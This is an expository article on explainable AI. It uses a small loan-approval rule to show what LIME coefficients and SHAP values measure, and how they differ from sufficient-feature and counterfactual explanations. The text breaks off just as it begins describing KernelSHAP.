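# What LIME and SHAP Scores Leave Unanswered: Sufficient Feature Values and Counterfactual Change

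## A prediction and three questions one can ask about it

LIME and SHAP are two methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Each assigns a number to every piece of information used in the prediction, and people usually read that number as how much the piece contributed. The methods belong to the field of explainable AI, which exists because the models that predict best are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. When a bank uses such a model to refuse a loan, or a clinic uses one to flag a patient, somebody wants to know why. But "why" can mean several different questions, and a list of contributions appears to answer only one of them.

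### Models, features and instances

A model here is a function that takes values for a fixed list of features (such as income, age, or whether an email contains a certain word) and returns a prediction. Each feature has a domain, which is the set of values it can take. The feature space is the set of all combinations of these values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ, where D₁ to Dₘ are the domains of the m features. These combinations need not occur in real life. If a model has features for age and number of children, a three-year-old with four children is a point in its feature space. An instance is one input together with the model's prediction for it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give essentially these definitions in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), and add the harmless condition that the model must not return the same prediction for every input.

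*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts from the observation that a yes/no classifier over discrete features is a function from feature values to decisions, however it was built. The paper's own classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a threshold, but a neural network or a clerk with a rulebook could produce exactly the same decisions.

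Explaining one prediction differs from explaining a whole model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They also warn that a feature can matter a great deal to the model overall but not at all near a particular instance, or the reverse. According to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), developers, validators and regulators in finance tend to care more about a model's overall behaviour, while a customer who has received a credit decision wants to know about that decision.

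Some methods describe the whole model directly. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy across a dataset. LIME and SHAP start from a single prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain the whole model only by selecting several representative predictions and explaining each one.

### A lender with one rule

Take a lender whose model looks at three yes/no features of an applicant: high income (I), savings (S) and a guarantor (G). Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model approves the loan if income is high and the applicant has savings or a guarantor (or both):

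approve = I AND (S OR G)

Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points in the feature space, so the complete model fits in a small table.

| I (high income) | S (savings) | G (guarantor) | Decision | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | first applicant |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse | second applicant |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
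| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | |

Two people apply, and the lender refuses both. The first has none of the three things, (0,0,0), and the second has only a guarantor, (0,0,1).

The warning from Ribeiro and colleagues applies here. Savings matter to this model because someone with a high income and no guarantor gets the loan only with savings. But savings make no difference in the four rows with low income. So neither of these two applicants would learn much about their own refusal from a statement about how much the lender's model relies on savings in general.

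Real models have too many possible inputs to list in a readable table. A table for 20 yes/no features would have 1,048,576 rows, and one for 30 would have more than a billion. If a feature can take any real value, no finite table can list every input. The lender's rule is useful because it is small enough to check every claim about it by hand.

### Three questions about a refusal

Here are three things that somebody might want to know about a refusal:

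- How much did each feature contribute to it?
- Which of the applicant's values are enough to guarantee it, whatever the other values might have been?
- Which changes to the applicant's values would bring approval?

Vidal and Ferry's (2026) survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, divides the methods in the same way. Attribution methods give each feature a score. A separate family picks out subsets of features, either because fixing them guarantees the output or because altering them changes it.

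All three kinds of answer appear in practice, or at least in proposals for practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues relay an example from insurance supervisors in which an insurer describes contributions, telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. In another of their examples, a bank describes a change that would have altered the outcome, telling a borrower that it refused the loan because of an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. They suggest that this sort of statement may suit laypeople better than a technical explanation.

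Shih and colleagues illustrate guarantees with an imaginary university that decides whether to admit applicants based on four yes/no features: work experience, a first-time application, a pass in the entrance exam and a good enough grade average. One admitted student has all four. Work experience and grades would have been enough, because all four rows of the admissions table in which an applicant has both end in admission. The student would still have got in if they had failed the exam and applied before.

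Now put the questions to the lender's first applicant, (0,0,0).

**Contribution.** The answer should be three numbers, one each for I, S and G, which the table does not give directly. One test is to change a single feature at a time and see whether the decision changes. Raising only the income gives the row (1,0,0), adding only savings gives (0,1,0), and adding only a guarantor gives the second applicant's row. All three are refusals, so by this test no feature contributed anything. A scoring method therefore has to look at more than single changes, and it needs a rule for turning what it finds into one number per feature. LIME fits a simple weighted formula to the model's outputs around the instance. SHAP averages the effect of learning a feature's value over all the orders in which one could learn the values. The two rules differ, and each involves choices that the table does not determine.

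**Sufficiency.** One can answer this question from the table alone. The lender refuses in all four rows with low income, so the applicant's low income guarantees refusal by itself. Lacking both savings and a guarantor also guarantees refusal, whatever the income, because the two rows with neither, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), are both refusals. Neither lack is enough alone, since (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) are approvals. The question therefore has two minimal answers, {I} and {S, G}. Larger sets such as {I, S} also guarantee refusal, but only because they contain one of these.

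**Change.** All three approved rows have a high income, so the first applicant has to change their income. Row (1,0,0) has a high income but isn't approved, so the applicant also needs savings or a guarantor. The smallest sets of changes that bring approval are {I, S} and {I, G}.

The last two questions have different answers for this applicant, because changing a value that guarantees the refusal does not necessarily undo it. Low income guarantees refusal, but the lender still refuses if only income changes. The absence of both savings and a guarantor also guarantees refusal, but an applicant who acquires both while still on a low income is in row (0,1,1), where the lender also refuses. The answer to each question is a set of features, or several sets, whereas the contribution question is answered with numbers.

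The answers also depend on the instance and can differ between people who get the same decision. For the second applicant, who has a guarantor, a high income alone would lead to approval, and the values of S and G no longer guarantee a decision.

A "guarantee" here covers every row of the table, including rows that may never describe a real customer. Suppose no applicant with a low income ever has both savings and a guarantor. The row (0,1,1) is still in the feature space, and low income guarantees refusal only because the lender would refuse in that row too. People disagree about whether an explanation should depend on inputs that never occur, and much of the argument over contribution scores comes back to this question.

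### Where the methods came from

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 with practical aims. In their first example, a doctor looks at a model's diagnosis of flu. LIME lists the symptoms with their weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then compare the list with medical knowledge.

A more telling case is a text classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, which would lead most people to trust it. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Any fair assessment of contribution scores has to account for cases like this, where the scores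 revealed a problem with the data without a guarantee or a change set.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP a year later in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that LIME and five other existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. Using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players, they argued that only one way of choosing the terms has a short list of desirable properties. Some of the methods they unified already used Shapley values, so the new contributions were the common framework and faster ways to estimate those values.

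The logic-based methods began at about the same time, but from different concerns. In 2018, Shih and colleagues asked the sufficiency question, which is which features can be fixed so that changing all the others leaves the decision the same. Later that year Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), extended the approach to any model that can be written as constraints for an automated reasoning program, including neural networks. They objected that most earlier work on explaining such models, including LIME, was heuristic and offered no guarantee of quality. Létoffé and colleagues date the start of logic-based explanation to these works of 2018 and 2019. The change question has its own literature on counterfactual explanations, which Vidal and Ferry define by citing Wachter and colleagues (2018).

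So far, LIME and SHAP scores are used far more than explanations based on sufficient feature values or counterfactuals. Létoffé and colleagues, who are critics of SHAP, call its use ubiquitous and quote a count of more than 34,000 citations for Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Citations are a loose measure of use, but evidence from practitioners points the same way. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen experts in language technology. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME, the two most common answers in this very small sample. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 financial firms. Among those already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, and the most popular were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

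Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under 2025 guidance from insurance supervisors, an insurer's use of a complex model could be conditional on using tools such as Shapley values or LIME, provided that people recognise the limits of those tools.

### The claim to be tested

Critics of the scores make a modest claim and an ambitious one. The modest claim is that someone could know the exact LIME or SHAP score for every feature of an instance and still be unable to work out which feature values guarantee the prediction or which changes would reverse it. One can test this claim without deciding what explanations are for. If an instance has the same scores under two models, but the sets of values that guarantee its prediction differ between them, then no one can recover those sets from the scores alone.

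Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP scores can mislead by giving weight to features that are in no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and a score of zero to features that are in one. They therefore want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions drawn with SHAP. They also quote other researchers who defend SHAP, acknowledging that some studies have pointed out its limitations but crediting it with demonstrated effectiveness and with contributing to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business. Calculation alone can't settle this dispute, because it depends partly on what a contribution score is supposed to measure.

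## What LIME's coefficients estimate

To test the modest claim, we need to know exactly what the scores are. We start with LIME because each of its scores is a coefficient in a linear regression. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means the regression concerns inputs near one instance, and "model-agnostic" means LIME needs only the model's outputs, not its internals.

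### From one prediction to a regression

Ribeiro and colleagues present LIME mainly for text and images. Take their classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. To explain its prediction for one post, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Describe the post by yes/no features that a person can read, one for each word it contains. All of them start at 1 (present). The classifier itself may work with something much less readable.
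2. Make thousands of altered posts by deleting words at random. The number of words that survive is random too.
3. Run the classifier on every altered post and record its output, for example the probability of "atheism".
4. Give each altered post a weight, which is close to 1 if it resembles the original and close to 0 if little of the original remains.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded outputs from the yes/no features, using at most K words. Errors on heavily weighted posts count for more.
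6. Report the coefficients of that formula.

In symbols, let x be the instance, f the model, z an altered input, z′ its yes/no description and g a candidate formula. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The term L is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the model's output and the formula's over all the altered inputs. Each altered input z has weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weight fall off quickly, so only inputs very similar to x matter. The term Ω penalises complexity. In the original paper, it is infinite for any formula with more than K non-zero coefficients, which rules such formulas out.

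Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks K features with the lasso (a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then fits those K by least squares. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that this selection offers no guarantee about which features are kept.

The official LIME package's documentation describes somewhat different choices for tabular data. A yes/no feature equals 1 when the altered row has the same value as the instance. For categorical features, the package draws new values according to their frequencies in the training data. It divides each continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles, so "income" becomes "income in the same quarter of the data as this applicant's". By default, it makes 5,000 altered rows, sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and uses ridge regression, which shrinks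 all the coefficients a little.

### The first applicant by hand

The lender approves applicants who have a high income and either savings or a guarantor. The first applicant has none of the three. Suppose we change each of the three values independently with probability p, and fit an unregularised linear formula to the lender's decisions (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). Because the changes are independent, each feature's coefficient in a large sample is the approval rate among rows where that feature changed, minus the approval rate among rows where it didn't.

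For income, the second rate is zero because the lender never approves anyone with a low income. When income changes to high, the lender approves unless savings and guarantor both stay absent, which happens with probability (1−p)². The coefficient is therefore 1 − (1−p)² = 2p − p².

Suppose the savings value has changed, so the altered applicant has savings. Approval then needs only a high income, which has probability p. Without savings, approval needs both a high income and a guarantor, which has probability p². The coefficient for savings is the difference, p − p² = p(1−p), and the same calculation holds for the guarantor.

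| Chance of changing each value (p) | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The last column is the share of the variation in the lender's decisions, over the altered rows, that the linear formula reproduces.

Choosing p is equivalent to choosing a kernel width. Changing each value with even odds and multiplying a row's weight by w for every changed value gives the same regression as changing each value with probability w/(1+w). So p = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1, which weights all eight rows equally. At p = 0.2, w is 0.25, and a row with two changes has one-sixteenth the weight of the original. Even odds with the package's default width for three columns are equivalent to p of about 0.426, and the coefficients are 0.67 for income and 0.24 for each of the others.

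Income comes first at every p in the table. But an applicant who read this as advice and raised only their income would still get a refusal. At p = 0.5 the full formula is

approval ≈ −0.25 + 0.75·I + 0.25·S + 0.25·G

For someone with a high income and nothing else, this gives 0.5, but the lender's actual output is 0. It is also wrong for the applicant's own row, where it gives −0.25.

Even the ranking depends on how the altered rows are drawn. The package draws categorical values with their training frequencies. Suppose that 80% of past applicants had a high income but only 10% had savings and 10% a guarantor. If we ignore the weighting by distance for simplicity, the coefficient for income is now the chance that an altered row has savings or a guarantor, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. For savings it is the chance of a high income without a guarantor, 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.72. The applicant and the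 lending rule are the same as before, but the change in the population of past applicants makes savings look almost four times as important as income.

### An average difference

This way of reading a coefficient holds well beyond the loan example. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the package's default procedure for continuous features, leaving out only the ridge penalty, which makes virtually no difference at the default settings. They proved that as the number of altered rows grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values, and they gave a formula for those values. When the kernel is wide enough for all rows to count equally, the coefficient for a feature with k bins is

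k/(k−1) × (average output when the feature is in the instance's bin − average output overall)

LIME samples each bin equally often, so a feature's coefficient equals the model's average output when the feature is in the instance's bin minus its average output when the feature is in any other bin. With a narrower kernel, these averages are weighted.

A LIME coefficient is the difference between two averages over artificial inputs that LIME generates near the instance, so it need not equal the effect of changing that feature for the instance itself. Savings and a guarantor can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Raising income changes the lender's decision in three of them, which is why income's coefficient is 0.75. The first applicant has the fourth combination, so raising this applicant's income would not change the decision.

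The coefficient also doesn't show whether a feature value guarantees the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) interprets LIME as estimating how much more often the prediction holds when a feature keeps its value than when it doesn't. At p = 0.5, the lender refuses 100% of the altered applicants with a low income and 25% of those with a high income. An applicant might care about the 100%, because it means that a low income guarantees refusal, but LIME reports only the difference between the two rates, 0.75. Rates of 90% and 15% would give the same difference, even though a low income would no longer guarantee refusal.

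The artificial inputs also ignore correlations between features. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the package draws each feature independently, so even features that are strongly correlated in the training data are uncorrelated in the altered rows. If nobody on a low income has both savings and a guarantor, LIME will still generate low-income applicants with both and average over the lender's decisions about them.

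### How bins and kernel width change the result

For a continuous feature, LIME's coefficient depends heavily on the bins. If a model multiplies a feature by 2 and the training values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the feature's averages within four equal bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance with the value 1 falls in the third bin. The other three bins average about −0.83, so the coefficient is 2 × (2.5 + 0.83), or about 6.7.

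An instance with the value −1 falls in the second bin and gets a coefficient of −6.7, although the model uses the feature in the same way. The sign therefore shows whether outputs are higher or lower in this part of the range than in the rest, but not whether increasing the feature would increase the output.

With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Both instances now fall in the middle bin, where the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten features. When they went from four bins to five, all ten coefficients became nearly zero. They object that the choice of bins should not remove meaningful features from an explanation.

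Two instances in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but two very similar instances on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different ones.

For a linear model, the effect of the kernel width depends on the version of LIME. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, studied a simplified version on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model doesn't use. At a width of 1, the coefficients for the two used features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model gives them equal influence. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. In their later analysis of the default procedure, however, the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model.

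The problem remains for non-linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the kernel width for a model trained on wine data and found that some coefficients changed sign. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) measured how common this can be on a credit dataset with 1,000 people and 20 features. They trained a random forest and computed LIME coefficients for the people held out from training. When they halved the kernel width, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign. This is one dataset and one model, but a loan applicant would presumably want to know whether a feature counted for or against them.

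Inputs far from the instance can also affect LIME's coefficients. Amoukou and Brunel built a model that uses one pair of features when a switch variable is negative and another pair when it is positive. LIME gave non-zero coefficients to a feature from the pair not in use, because the switch variable had changed sign in some of the altered inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a related artefact, in which a feature gets a positive coefficient although the model is flat around the instance, because the model has a bump far away that lies in the same bin along that feature. They expect such artefacts to be less visible when there are many features.

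No width is correct in general, and according to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers are still debating how to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for nearby alternatives. It also notes that one method of computing SHAP values is the same regression with different weights. This view of locality seems right, because asking what would happen if you saved a little more requires a different neighbourhood from asking how you compare with typical applicants, and the data can't determine which question a person is asking.

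### Differences between runs

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same instance can give different coefficients. *Green LIME* calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Ribeiro and colleagues had argued that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight.

The effect of the noise depends on the number of samples and features. In the loan example at p = 0.5, the standard error of the income coefficient is about 0.07 with 50 altered rows and 0.007 with 5,000, so a user with the default settings would get a coefficient very close to 0.75 every time. In Garreau and von Luxburg's tests on linear models with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 rows were enough for the coefficients to cluster around the predicted values.

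LIME's coefficients are harder to estimate with a narrow kernel, because most samples then get almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients come close to their limiting values once the number of samples reaches a bound, but this bound grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature. Reducing the kernel width σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. The bound is sufficient even in the worst case, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

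Several variants of LIME are designed to remove the noise. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes two. DLIME replaces random alteration with clusters of existing data, so its result is the same on every run, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists many more, including S-LIME, which estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.

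Drawing more samples reduces the noise in LIME's coefficients but not their dependence on bins and kernel width. Even with infinitely many samples, the first applicant's income coefficient would be exactly 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.36 at p = 0.2.

### Where the coefficients predict well

If the lender instead used a points system with an output such as 0.5·I + 0.3·S + 0.2·G, the regression above would recover 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every p, and each coefficient would be exactly the effect of changing that feature. A smooth model behaves almost like this over a small enough region, because its slope changes little there. If the model is close to linear over the changes of interest, LIME's coefficients predict the effects of those changes. For continuous features, this requires a version of LIME that doesn't bin them.

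The lending rule isn't linear, but it is nearly linear for some applicants. The second applicant has a guarantor but lacks the income and savings. Repeating the calculation at p = 0.05 gives coefficients of 0.95 for income, almost nothing for savings, and 0.05 for having the guarantor. These are close to the true effects of single changes, since raising the income brings approval and neither of the other changes does anything alone. As p approaches zero, the coefficients approach those effects. The first applicant's coefficients all go to zero, because no single change would bring approval.

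LIME needs a wider neighbourhood than this to show that the first applicant's income matters in combination with other features. Its ability to do so is an advantage over testing one change at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with models that used at most ten features for any instance, so they knew which features LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average, for both logistic regression and decision trees. A greedy method that removed one feature at a time did substantially worse on the trees, where a single change often has no effect.

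Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model never uses. They also showed that a small change to the model can change the coefficients only by a limited amount.

This defence has fairly clear limits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a local method may not give reliable answers about changes that reach outside its neighbourhood, as the changes a refused applicant needs often do. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that if a model is highly non-linear even near the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed estimating how well the formula fits the altered inputs and showing the user that estimate.

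The package returns such a fit score. At p = 0.05, the score is 0.95 for the second applicant but only 0.14 for the first, which correctly indicates that the first applicant's coefficients describe the lender badly. Newer methods can also improve the fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear alternative, HF-LIME, had significantly smaller errors than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. But the score is an average over all the altered inputs, so a formula with a good score can still fit poorly on the input that matters to the applicant. At p = 0.5, the first applicant's formula has a fairly good score of 0.73, but its largest error is on the row where only their income has changed.

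## What SHAP's values estimate

LIME's coefficients for the first applicant depended on the chance of altering each value, and no particular chance is the right one. SHAP requires fewer such choices. Lloyd Shapley showed in the early 1950s that only one way of dividing a total among players meets a few conditions of fairness. Lundberg and Lee adopted this division, called the Shapley value. But many disagreements about SHAP arise because the conditions don't determine what a group of players would earn without the others.

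### A game with features as players

A cooperative game consists of players and a value function v, which gives every set of players a worth. In SHAP the players are the features. The worth of a set T is the model's average output when the features in T keep the instance's values and the rest vary. Lundberg and Lee define it as a conditional expectation:

v(T) = E[ f(z) | z agrees with x on T ]

Here f is the model, x is the instance, and z is a random input from the baseline, the distribution of inputs that SHAP compares the instance against. If T is empty, v(T) is the model's average output over the baseline. If T contains every feature, v(T) is the model's output for the instance.

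The first applicant has a low income, no savings and no guarantor. If the baseline is the eight rows of the lender's table, all equally likely, then v(∅) = 3/8, because three rows are approvals. The lender never approves anyone with a low income, so v({I}) = 0. Of the four rows without savings, only (1,0,1) is an approval, so v({S}) = 1/4. Similarly, v({G}) = 1/4. Every larger set has the value 0, because it includes either the low income or both the lack of savings and the lack of a guarantor.

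We can learn the applicant's three values one at a time. If income comes first, the expected approval rate drops from 3/8 to 0, and the other two values don't change it further. If savings come first, the rate drops to 1/4, and whichever value comes next takes it to 0. A feature's contribution therefore depends on the order, and its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all orders.

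| Order of learning | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, S, G | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| I, G, S | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| S, I, G | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| S, G, I | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| G, I, S | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| G, S, I | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 |

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For m features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

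where the sum runs over all sets T that don't contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to T. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i: there are |T|! ways to arrange those features, (m − |T| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after i, and m! orders altogether. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Income's score is therefore (−3/8)/3 + (−1/4)/6 + (−1/4)/6 + 0 = −5/24.

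### The conditions that single out this average

Shapley's conditions, which the literature calls axioms, are these:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all features) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy, and other researchers call it completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
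- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

Additivity is the least obvious of the four. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) defend a version of it in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They argue that scores force a linear description onto the model, so the scores should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

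If a condition is dropped, other rules also satisfy the rest. Without symmetry, for example, one could always use the order S, I, G. This rule satisfies efficiency, dummy and additivity, but it gives the first applicant's savings −1/8 and the guarantor 0, although the two play identical roles in the lender's decisions. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their uniqueness theorem because they believed their other properties made it redundant. One of those properties is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. Sundararajan and Najmi used a fixed order of this kind to show that symmetry isn't redundant. Adding symmetry back as a condition repairs the theorem.

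LIME doesn't satisfy efficiency in general. Its formula for the first applicant at p = 0.5 gave −0.25 for the applicant's own row, where the lender's output is 0. SHAP's scores give the right output, 3/8 − 5/24 − 2/24 − 2/24 = 0.

### What the scores divide

The first applicant's scores divide the gap between the prediction for this applicant (0) and the average prediction (3/8). Low income accounts for five ninths of the gap, and lack of savings and lack of a guarantor each account for two ninths. All three scores are negative because each value lowers the expected approval rate on average over the orders.

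Raising only this applicant's income would change nothing, so a score of −5/24 doesn't mean that a high income would raise their approval rate by 5/24. The value v({I}) = 0 shows that a low income guarantees refusal, but the score doesn't show this because it averages the difference involving v({I}) with the others.

Lundberg and Lee note that if the features of a linear model are independent, the SHAP score of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's coefficient times its difference from the average. So even for a linear model, a SHAP score isn't the effect of changing the feature. In the points system 0.5·I + 0.3·S + 0.2·G, a high income adds 0.5, which LIME's regression recovered. But the SHAP score of a low income would be −0.45 if 90% of the baseline had a high income, and −0.05 if only 10% did.

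Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two features, each of which can be 1 or 2. If 2 is rarer for one feature than for the other, an instance with the value 2 for both gets unequal scores, although the model treats the features identically. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the feature whose value is further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual. The two features are symmetric in the model but not in the game, so Shapley's symmetry condition still holds. The reply seems right if the question is why this prediction differs from the average, which is what SHAP's scores address.

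The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Here are the first applicant's scores against four of them:

| Baseline | Average output | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight rows, equally likely | 0.375 | −0.208 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 80% high income, 10% savings, 10% guarantor, independently | 0.152 | −0.077 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| One applicant with high income and savings only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
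| One applicant with low income, savings and a guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Savings looked almost four times as important as income when LIME drew its altered rows from the population in the second row. Using the same population, SHAP still ranks income first, with about twice the score of savings. In the third row, the guarantor scores zero because the comparison applicant has no guarantor either.

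Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, so that only changeable features receive a score. The last row of the table applies their suggestion to someone who can't raise their income. Every score is zero because savings and a guarantor wouldn't bring approval, so there is no difference in output to divide among the features. They admit that choosing a baseline is extra work for the user, and that sometimes no single choice is compelling. The user can then average over a distribution of baselines instead.

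### Filling in the missing features

In the examples so far, the features are independent, so knowing an applicant's income doesn't help predict their savings. In real data it usually does, and there is then more than one way to let the remaining features vary.

The conditional method, which follows Lundberg and Lee's definition, averages over inputs that resemble the instance on T, so the other features take values consistent with those in T. The marginal method, which many papers call interventional, sets the features in T to the instance's values and draws the rest from the baseline without regard to T. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent.

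An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows the difference. A lender's model receives each applicant's income and tax band, but it ignores income and approves exactly those in the higher band. In the data, a high income and the higher band always go together, and half of all applicants have both. For one of these applicants, the model's output is 1 (approval) and the average output is 1/2, so SHAP has a gap of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 to divide between the two features.

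With marginal filling-in, fixing the income leaves the expected approval rate at 1/2, because the tax band still varies freely. Income therefore gets 0 and the tax band gets the full 1/2. With conditional filling-in, knowing that the income is high reveals the tax band, so the expected approval rate rises to 1. Whichever feature is fixed first gets the full 1/2, so each gets 1/4 when averaged over the two orders.

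A third approach uses causal knowledge. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives up symmetry. In this example, a high income puts people in the higher tax band, so income always comes before tax band.

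| Method | Tax band | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conditional, causes before effects | 0 | 1/2 |

All the rows are correct, but they measure different things. The marginal scores show which inputs affect the model's calculation. The conditional scores show how informative each fact is about the output. The last row traces the output to its origin in the applicant's life, which may be what a court or a social scientist wants to know.

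Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal method is the right one for explaining a model because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should set their values without changing the distribution of the others, which gives the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee used this expectation only to approximate the conditional one, which is hard to estimate, by assuming that the features are independent. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation explains the model better than the conditional definition does, and trying to improve it by estimating conditional distributions makes SHAP worse.

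Sundararajan and Najmi found further problems with the conditional method in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also got non-zero conditional scores. Continuous features cause another problem when the training data is used as the distribution. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, any one of those values identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole gap, so all ten get equal scores. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

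Duplicating a feature can also change its total score. Suppose a model approves applicants who have both a high income and savings, the two are independent, and half of applicants have each. For an approved applicant, each feature scores 3/8. Now suppose the data include savings twice, from two databases that always agree. Kumar and colleagues derive a formula that gives conditional scores of 5/12 for income and 1/6 for each copy of savings. The copies total 1/3, less than the original 3/8, although the model's decision about every real applicant is the same. Kumar and colleagues note that if one feature is sensitive and another is a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits could get different numbers just because they count the features differently.

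But the marginal method, like LIME, relies on unrealistic inputs. In the tax example, these include people with a high income in the lower tax band. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Almost every artificial input breaks this relation, so the scores depend on how the model behaves where it had very little training data. They also argue that the conditional method is better at detecting proxies, since a feature the model doesn't use can still carry the information that affects its output. This may matter to someone investigating whether a lender discriminates through postcodes.

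I don't think one method can serve both purposes, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that studies report the value function and reference inputs along with the scores.

### How programs compute the scores

The exact formula needs v(T) for every set of features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and each v(T) is an average over the baseline.

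One way to approximate the scores is to sample random orders and average the contributions. For the first applicant's income, 100 random orders give a standard error of about 0.016, against a true score of −0.208. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer model evaluations for similar accuracy. It works as follows:

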